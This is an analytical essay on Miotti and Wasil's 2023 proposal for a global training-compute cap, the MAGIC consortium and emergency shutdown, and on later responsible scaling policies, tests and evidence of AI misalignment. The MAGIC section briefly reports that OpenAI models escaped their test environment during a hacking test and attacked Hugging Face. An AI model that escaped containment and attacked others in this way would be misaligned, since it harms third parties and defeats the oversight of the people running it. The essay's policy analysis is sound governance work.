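# Miotti and Wasil's "Taking Control": a global compute cap, the MAGIC consortium and emergency shutdown powers

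## The 2023 paper and the voluntary commitments it opposed

*Taking control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is a policy paper on how governments could reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction. Miotti and Wasil wrote it for the governments attending the UK AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and posted it on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. They wanted those governments to agree on hard limits to AI development. Before the summit, they drew up a scale for judging its outcome, on which merely endorsing voluntary measures by companies counted as "insufficient".

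Miotti and Wasil both worked at ControlAI, the campaign organisation that Miotti leads. Miotti also belonged to Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up. A companion paper by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis describes MAGIC, the international AI laboratory at the centre of the plan, and a companion draft treaty puts the worldwide limit on computing power into legal form.

The paper has two versions. The first lists Miotti and Wasil as equal authors. The revision of 28 September 2025 lists only Miotti, and its bibliography now credits the draft treaty to Miotti rather than to both. The proposals did not change.

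### Scaling and training compute

Miotti and Wasil trace the danger to one activity, scaling, by which they mean building AI systems that are ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque. In their view, most applied AI research, such as software that detects cancers or trades shares, has nothing to do with it. This claim lets them propose severe limits on a few companies while promising to leave the rest of the field alone.

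Miotti and Wasil rely mostly on expert testimony to establish the danger. They cite the 2023 statement in which leading researchers and the heads of the three most advanced AI companies called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10–25%. They mention biological attacks and loss of control to rogue systems as routes to disaster but do not argue step by step from larger models to extinction, so the paper offers little to persuade readers who distrust the experts.

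Limiting scaling requires a way to measure it, and the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that computers perform while training a model. During training, a language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under the 10^24 at which Miotti and Wasil would start their ban.

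Compute also appealed to Miotti and Wasil because a government could hope to detect training on that scale. Such training takes large quantities of expensive, specialised chips, and in 2023 only a few data centres held enough of them.

Miotti and Wasil make three proposals. A global compute cap would ban the training of any model above a set amount of compute. Only MAGIC could exceed the cap, and it would keep the means to shut AI down in an emergency. Companies building large systems below the cap would first have to convince a regulator that the risks were acceptably low.

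### Five objections to responsible scaling policies

In September 2023 the testing organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, published a definition of a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* says such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. Anthropic had adopted the first RSP a week earlier. The British government then put "responsible capabilities scaling" on the summit's list of topics, which explains why Miotti and Wasil spent a whole section of a short paper attacking it. The section opens with a remark by the physicist Max Tegmark, who compared the phrase to "clean coal".

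Miotti and Wasil's main objection is that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In other high-risk industries, a company has to show that its plans are safe before it goes ahead. Under an RSP, they argue, a company may keep scaling until somebody shows that its models are already dangerous. When the risk is extinction, waiting for that proof is self-defeating, since it may arrive at the same time as the harm.

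They add that nobody enforces an RSP. The company writes the policy, decides how much risk is worth taking and faces no penalty for breaking the policy. METR and Anthropic both allowed for a company to drop its limits if the company itself judged a competitor to be more dangerous.

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in 2023 it admitted that it did not yet know what the fourth level, ASL-4, would have to contain. Miotti and Wasil concluded that the ASL-4 safeguards did not exist. They also complained that an RSP did not oblige a company to say how it would respond if a test found a dangerous ability, whether by pausing, informing anyone or doing something else. Finally, they argued that testing works only if somebody has a complete list of dangerous abilities and scenarios, and that people regularly discover new abilities in models that millions already use.

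The complaint about missing commitments was the weakest of the five when they made it. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic had therefore made a commitment, though one can doubt that it would have kept it.

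### What supporters of the policies replied

Two essays from October 2023 argue for RSPs. Both appeared shortly before the paper, so they respond to the general criticism at the time rather than to Miotti and Wasil in particular.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, distinguished two kinds of test in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). A capabilities evaluation tests whether a model could do something harmful if it tried, and Hubinger thought careful engineers could already run these reliably. A safety evaluation tests whether the model would try, and nobody knew how to do that well. He argued that capabilities evaluations are enough while models are too weak to take over from humans. After that, a developer would have to understand the inner workings of its model well enough to show that it is not deceiving anyone. A developer that could not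 show this would have to stop scaling until it could.

That is a demand for affirmative proof, and it considerably narrows the dispute over the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want the developer to carry the burden as soon as a system is large. Hubinger would shift it to the developer once tests show that a system is capable enough to be dangerous. Which approach is safer depends on whether the tests give warning in time, so Miotti and Wasil's fifth objection matters more than its place at the end of their list suggests.

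Hubinger also argued that companies find it easier to give up future profits than present ones, so they would agree to strict conditions for models that did not exist yet. Once most of them had agreed, governments could impose the same conditions on the rest. People who call for a pause presumably have some condition in mind for ending it, and Hubinger advised them to get that condition written into RSPs.

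Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the idea, was more guarded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He guessed that a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, but said that a lot of risk would remain. He conceded that the name might be wrong, since it is hard to call a private company "responsible" if it causes a 1% risk of extinction. He thought a lasting, worldwide and well-enforced pause that also covered chip production would reduce the risk further, but it looked unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. A pause in the West alone might even backfire, because chips would pile up in the meantime, allowing a faster catch-up later, and development could move to laxer countries.

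Neither side thought voluntary promises were enough, and METR said in the document that defined the RSP that it expected them to be insufficient. They disagreed about how such promises would affect the prospects for regulation. Christiano believed they made it more likely and would have had "significant reservations" otherwise. Miotti and Wasil feared that governments would accept them in place of regulation.

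### How the commitments have held up

Anthropic's policy is the best test case, since it was the first and the company keeps a public log of its changes.

Anthropic later revised its pledge to pause. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company released Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that its announcement called a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from the company's models. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified on its updates page that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even when the policy does not require it.

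A freedom to pause is much weaker than a promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has some conditional promises in an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Even so, the complaint that an RSP leaves the company's response open, which misdescribed Anthropic's 2023 policy, fits the 2026 policy better.

The rewrite also confirms the objection about enforcement. In 2023, Christiano pointed out that Anthropic could change its policy with a public notice and its own board's approval, and he asked for independent oversight. There is now a little. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees within Anthropic's own governance, can request an outside review of the Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic can revise the document that grants the Trust this power.

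Smaller lapses show how self-policing works in practice. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some of the tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but it was also free to extend the deadline it had missed.

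The evidence on the burden of proof points the other way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk is low. It makes eight claims about misalignment, in which models pursue goals their makers did not intend. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and another is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil wrote that experts did not know how to show that a system was safe. Anthropic now at least attempts to do so in public, although it does not have to convince a regulator.

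The tests have become harder to rely on, much as Miotti and Wasil expected. Until early 2026 one of Anthropic's thresholds was AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The rewritten policy, released two weeks later, set a different threshold, which the company clarified in April as AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared this newer threshold met, based on what it expects from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though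 this assessment is uncertain". These events weaken the arguments of both sides. The tests did not settle the matter, but Anthropic also made its declaration without waiting for proof of danger, whereas the 2023 paper said an RSP would have it wait.

Some goals are now concrete enough to check. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method was to match the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October. The goal covers one kind of misuse and does not address loss of control.

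The strongest evidence against Miotti and Wasil is that Anthropic has held models back. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and to improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already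 moved. No incident had forced the decision, but by delaying to gain time for safeguards, the company conceded that they were not ready.

Anthropic's commitments have not satisfied its critics. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement on Anthropic's risk-taking. Their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement, which was published the day before Anthropic's stock market debut in November.

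Hubinger and Christiano can claim a partial success on regulation. GovAI says company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. None of these laws caps training compute, and progress was slower than Hubinger's plan needed. A reader who reviewed Hubinger's essay at the start of 2025 thought that if powerful AI came soon, neither good policies at 80% of companies nor durable American regulation was likely. The reader still thought RSPs imposed through international regulation could deserve the essay's title. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the plan's second step.

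In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei now also calls for legislation, but he rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would limit how fast AI may be used to build better AI. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

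## The compute cap and the evidence of safety required below it

The cap and the safety requirement below it divide AI development into three tiers by training compute. Developers can work freely below a danger threshold, answer to a MAGIC-certified regulator above it, and must stop at a higher moratorium threshold, which is the cap. Miotti and Wasil set the cap at 10^24 FLOP but gave no figure for the danger threshold. Miotti's (2023) draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets that threshold at 10^21 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the cap.

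The treaty goes further than the paper. Each member state would have to ban deploying, transferring, possessing and using models above 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing them, for both civilian and military purposes. It would also have to ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the compute used. The treaty defines human-level AI as AI that matches humans "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Miotti and Wasil describe the systems of 2023 in almost the same words, so a strict reader could conclude that this second ban already applied to GPT-4.

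The treaty also defines FLOP too narrowly, as 32-bit operations. Most developers train large models mainly with 16-bit numbers, and some use 8-bit ones, because less precise arithmetic runs faster. Under a literal reading of this definition, a training run done entirely at 16 bits would count as zero FLOP. Counting operations at any precision would fix this.

### Which models the cap would catch

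OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the cap would allow. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation is Meta's Llama 2 70B, which is just under the cap at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Its successor Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 times the cap.

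Miotti and Wasil describe 10^24 as "around the size of ChatGPT". OpenAI has not published the compute used to train ChatGPT's models, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2.6 × 10^24 for GPT-3.5, which powered the free version in 2023, and about 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which powered the paid one. The description is roughly right for the free version but about twenty times too low for the paid one. Both estimates are above the cap, so the treaty would have required OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, although the phrase suggests a freeze at the 2023 level.

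According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have since probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, and compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. Longterm Wiki reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the number above 10^24 must be higher. Anyone can download some of the models above the cap, so a ban on possession would apply to everyone who has a copy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate the training compute of two such models at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

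The claim that the cap would leave the vast majority of AI innovation "unimpeded" therefore needs qualifying. It is probably true of projects that train their own models, since a system for spotting tumours needs far less than 10^24 FLOP, but it is false of the many businesses that train nothing and build on somebody else's large model. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, avoid this problem. Their draft agreement applies the same 10^24 limit to new training runs, so people could keep using existing models.

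The lower threshold would also affect more people than Miotti and Wasil imply. Training a model with one billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens takes 10^21 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, and a single chip running at 40% of that speed reaches 10^21 FLOP in a month. Many university groups could do that. Scher and colleagues start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP.

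### The reasons given for 10^24

Miotti and Wasil give several reasons for setting the cap at 10^24, but none supports that specific number. They cite Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1998 extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected machines to match the human brain in the 2020s. But Moravec was comparing operations per second, whereas the cap limits the total number of operations used in training. They also point to GPT-4's exam results, including a score at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, but GPT-4 took about twenty times the compute they would permit. Finally, they quote forecasts that AGI could come within a few years, including one from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who gave it a 50% chance by 2028. Those forecasts are a reason to act quickly, but they would support a cap at 10^23 or 10^25 equally well.

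"Taking Control" provides the basis for a better argument, because it states that the frontier systems of 2023 were not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks. If so, a cap at 10^24, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, leaves a safety margin. Scher and colleagues defend the same figure more directly. They argue that the limit should be conservative because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

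Miotti and Wasil also confuse the effects of setting the threshold too low and too high. They write that if it is "too low", somebody could develop AGI outside MAGIC, and that if it is "too high", safe development would be delayed. A higher threshold permits more development, so the two terms should be swapped. The mistake is in both versions of the paper. Their meaning is clear from the context, but a government that followed the sentence literally would raise the limit to be safer.

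### How a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed cap becomes weaker every year. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 23 (2^4.5) in three years. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could then build what would have taken 2.3 × 10^25 at the start, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At that rate, the twentyfold margin would last from the paper's publication until about autumn 2026.

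The eight-month figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Newer estimates vary far more widely than that interval. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10 times a year, with individual results between 2 and 400, and calls its own method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end, and its estimate depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

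| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP buys after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 times | 10^27 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2 × 10^29 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* probably gives the most sensible reading of this spread. It says that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, but the source of the gain makes no difference to the cap.

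If the tenfold annual rate is right, the compute needed halves about every three and a half months. To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to cut it tenfold every year, and after three years it would reach 10^21, the original danger threshold. They would then be trying to ban an amount of computation that one H100 can do in a month. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the cap would take between six and seven years to fall that far.

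These rates come from a world without a cap, and a cap might slow them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured improvement came from the growth in compute itself, because some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If nobody could run larger ones, those gains might stop. MIRI's high figure measures how little compute later models need to match earlier ones. Some of that reduction may come from training small models on the output of big ones, and a cap would prevent developers from training new big ones.

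AI itself may have the opposite effect. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. This measures overall progress rather than compute saved, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the finding gives no reason to expect the cap to hold for longer than the older figures imply.

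Miotti anticipated this problem. Under the treaty, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, and the treaty's summary says that both thresholds will need to come down. Lowering them would work against slow, steady progress in efficiency, but less well against a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Lowering the limit also raises an awkward question about models trained legally the year before, since the treaty bans possession as well as training.

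If the cap is cut repeatedly, it will eventually cover training runs too small for inspectors to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that developers could in time train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters of chips, and that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well, though they admit that this is "normally a bad idea". Miotti's treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not limit it, which makes the treaty easier to accept but means the cap would stay effective for a much shorter time.

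The cap also does not count compute used after training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally do better when they use more compute on each question. Miotti's remedy is again to lower the limit, and the treaty mentions new prompting techniques among the reasons for doing so. But the extra ability depends partly on how much compute a user is willing to pay for, so a regulator could not infer it from the training run. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training, and that controls on use would be more invasive.

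### Who would enforce it

Miotti and Wasil proposed that governments enforce the cap by monitoring the few data centres large enough for advanced training. A government that found a forbidden training run could order the developer, or the company renting out the chips, to stop it. Countries that joined would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that did not, and could also sanction them.

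Under the treaty, states would report the quantity and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips. They would acknowledge that somebody must verify these reports and look for secret facilities, but they would promise only to negotiate in good faith about inspections by outsiders. Until those negotiations finished, the system would depend on governments reporting honestly.

Scher and colleagues do not trust them to. They would have intelligence agencies track down existing chips through supply records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and give inspectors physical access. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the rule helps enforce the ban quite well. It does much less to enforce the monitored tier, which begins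 at 10^22 FLOP, because 16 chips would reach that in only 18 days.

The compute treaty would require its member states to pass laws restricting their own citizens and firms, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Miotti used as a model. The objection that treaties bind states, while the developers are companies, is therefore not a strong one.

Which states join matters far more. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second country ratified it, so it could do so without the United States or China. A member could also withdraw at six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, and a rival's breakthrough in AI would surely qualify. Miotti and Wasil wanted the United States or Britain to impose a national cap before any treaty, which would at least start where the leading companies are. Scher and colleagues estimate that if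 only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so their proposed agreement starts with a coalition led by the United States and China.

### Proving safety between the thresholds

Miotti and Wasil call their rules for the middle tier "gating critical experiments". A developer would have to provide affirmative evidence of safety before building a system and before releasing it, and government inspectors would verify the results.

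Their examples of such evidence are demanding. A company might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, knows every fact the model has learned, can keep it from learning chosen facts and can prevent it from ever producing certain content. It might also need a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, which Miotti and Wasil treat as the bare minimum. It might even have to show that bypassing the model's safeguards (jailbreaking) would cost more than, say, $100,000.

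The jailbreak criterion is the easiest to test, since a regulator could pay people to attempt jailbreaks. But this test would measure the cost of finding a method, which the finder could then share for free. The other criteria are well beyond current science for any large language model. Miotti and Wasil say the list is illustrative and admit that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

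They call this "concerning" but do not work out its consequences. If nobody can supply the evidence and the regulator is strict, the middle tier is a ban, and the real cap is 10^21 rather than 10^24. If the regulator accepts less, companies are back to arguing over how much testing is enough, as they do under RSPs. The treaty is closer to the second outcome. It calls for developers between the thresholds to follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. A company could do all of that without proving that its model is safe.

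Miotti and Wasil cite nuclear power as a precedent, where engineers estimate the probability of accidents and compare it with a fixed limit. They say that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor developers to show that a reactor has less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby. This misdescribes the commission's 1986 policy statement on safety goals, which says that the risk of fatal cancer from running the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If about 2 in 1,000 people die of cancer each year, the plant should add no more than 2 deaths per million people each year. The figure is also a goal that guides the commission's rules, rather than a test that each applicant must pass.

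The correct version better supports the case made in "Taking Control", because it shows a regulator deciding how much additional mortality is tolerable and stating it as a number. It does not help with the harder half of the problem, which is estimating the risk. Reactor engineers can base their estimates on the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have nothing comparable for deception.

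### Later limits on compute and capability

No government has adopted such a ban. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the proposed cap, but does not ban models above it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk, so its provider has extra duties to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

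In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed proposals for international agreements and recommended a conditional treaty. Above a compute threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This resembles Miotti and Wasil's middle tier, but it has no absolute ban above it and shifts some of the burden of proof back to the auditors.

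In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose directly limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of limiting compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards, a form of affirmative evidence, before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

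OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should use it as a common measure, and he published OpenAI's own scores as a first step.

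If developers find a way to train an equally good predictor with less compute, a limit on perplexity stays as strict as before, while a cap of 10^24 FLOP becomes looser. But measuring perplexity requires access to the model, whereas a government can estimate compute from outside by counting chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores are hard to compare between companies that split text into tokens differently, and that perplexity captures only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

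That last weakness is serious. On OpenAI's published scores, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of the company's progress in between, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed all of that progress.

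## MAGIC: one authorised developer with emergency shutdown powers

Under the cap, only one organisation, MAGIC, could build more powerful AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* as exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collectively supported by its member states. Miotti and Wasil also propose that it enforce the cap and run the emergency shutdown system.

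Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because they think audits come too late. An AI system might improve rapidly during training, so somebody has to watch the training as it happens and be able to abort it. This does not require a single developer, since inspectors could watch several laboratories. Miotti and Wasil give a better reason for a monopoly, which is that a sole developer can stop without a rival overtaking it.

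### How MAGIC would work

MAGIC would begin with the largest models of the day, which in 2023 meant models at the level of GPT-4. Before building a bigger one, its researchers would try to build an equally capable system that they could understand better and prove safe. If that worked, they would slowly make it more capable. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

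Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial evidence that safer designs work, but they mention two candidates. Cognitive emulation, which Miotti's employer Conjecture was pursuing, tries to make a system's limits predictable by imitating human reasoning. The open agency model separates the part of a system that models the world from the parts that plan and act. They concede that neither could compete with an ordinary black-box model that had more compute, so safer designs would need a cap to protect them.

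Successful safety research could also be dangerous. A method that gets the same ability out of a smaller black box would make a system safer, but applying it to the largest models would make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

The starting point has also become riskier. Miotti and Wasil believed that the models of 2023 were too weak to cause extinction, so experimenting on them made sense. A consortium that began with the largest models of 2026 would inherit systems like the OpenAI models described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, those models broke out of their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

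Security at MAGIC would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments, under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for leaking and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that large secrets can be kept. The project hid its purpose from the public from 1942 to 1946, but Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb. Rival states are also the most likely to steal MAGIC's work, so the example supports the opposite conclusion.

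Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than centralised, secret research. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure.

### What members would gain

MAGIC's first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A medical discovery costs little to share, so all members could have it. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would then have to divide the profits from automating a large fraction of economic work. Hausenloy and colleagues call for an equitable way to do this but do not say what it would be.

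Miotti and Wasil choose a poor precedent for sharing. They credit TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, with giving developing countries access to medicines. But TRIPS required countries to grant patents on medicines, and poorer members had to campaign for the right to use its exceptions, which the organisation confirmed at Doha in 2001.

The export controls on countries that stayed out would extend to chip designs and the machines that make chips. Miotti and Wasil would also reward countries that joined with access to MAGIC's technical expertise. Because openness conflicts with security, Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. Countries outside that group would get little of the promised expertise.

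The threats would also be least effective against the countries that matter most, the United States and China. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so other countries could not easily use chip supplies to put pressure on the United States. Washington had already restricted China's access to these chips in 2022, so a further threat would have little effect there, although an offer to lift the restrictions might be a strong incentive.

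Hausenloy and colleagues say that they do not address political feasibility. They imagine the United States and a few other countries each imposing a moratorium and then building a treaty on it. Under Miotti and Wasil's timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed within 12 months of the Bletchley summit.

### Whether anybody should be exempt

One early reader of the proposals supported a cap but thought exempting MAGIC was a very bad idea. The case for a cap is that nobody, including an international body, knows how to build AGI safely. If the cap is low enough to exceed safely, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects, and if exceeding it is dangerous, MAGIC should not do so either. The reader also thought a ban without exceptions would be easier to defend, because people can accept that something is too dangerous for everyone but will resist being told that a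 more responsible group may do it.

Miotti and Wasil answer that MAGIC would go ahead only once its researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could do so safely. If MAGIC strictly followed that rule, it would be no more dangerous than a ban, because it would build nothing until the reason for the ban no longer applied. A developer without competitors could also take years over each step.

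MAGIC would help to judge its own evidence. Miotti and Wasil object to responsible scaling policies because a company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. MAGIC would have no shareholders, but it would have ambitious scientists, a large budget and governments waiting for results. World leaders would have to agree, but they would depend on MAGIC's researchers to explain the evidence. An outside body with the power to refuse would answer the objection much better, but neither paper proposes one.

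The draft treaty comes closer to what the critic wanted. Article II requires member states to ban civilian and military development above the cap and names no exempt body. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith over an international agency, which would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and research how to control highly powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built and deployed safely.

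The treaty therefore conflicts with the MAGIC paper. GPT-4 is well above the cap, so MAGIC's first experiments would involve models that Article II bans. Either the agency would have to study weaker systems or the members would have to amend the treaty. Article VI also refers to lifting the threshold rather than granting the agency a licence. Under a literal reading, evidence that one careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely might end the ban for every company.

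### Concentrated power and a rival design

Even a perfectly safe MAGIC would be worrying. It would own the only AI above the cap, decide how much everybody else could build, certify the national regulators and help run the shutdown system. If its research succeeded, whoever controlled MAGIC would control a technology that could replace much of the world's labour. Miotti and Wasil promise "democratic oversight", but neither paper specifies a voting rule or who could dismiss MAGIC's management.

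Secrecy would make abuse harder to expose. The draft treaty calls for protecting people who report dangerous AI development to their government or a trusted international agency. That protection would have to override MAGIC's confidentiality agreements, or a scientist who reported a project they thought reckless would risk prison.

Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the current situation is worse, because a few companies are making the same decisions in private and most countries have no say. That is a fair point about legitimacy, but competition between the companies limits what any of them can do alone, and MAGIC would deliberately remove that limit.

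Combining the jobs of developer and regulator has a bad history as well. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because of that conflict. Miotti and Wasil treat one of its successors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as a model.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the work among four institutions:

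- National regulators would require notice and risk assessments before the largest training runs, and might eventually have to approve each run.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise these national rules and monitor compliance.
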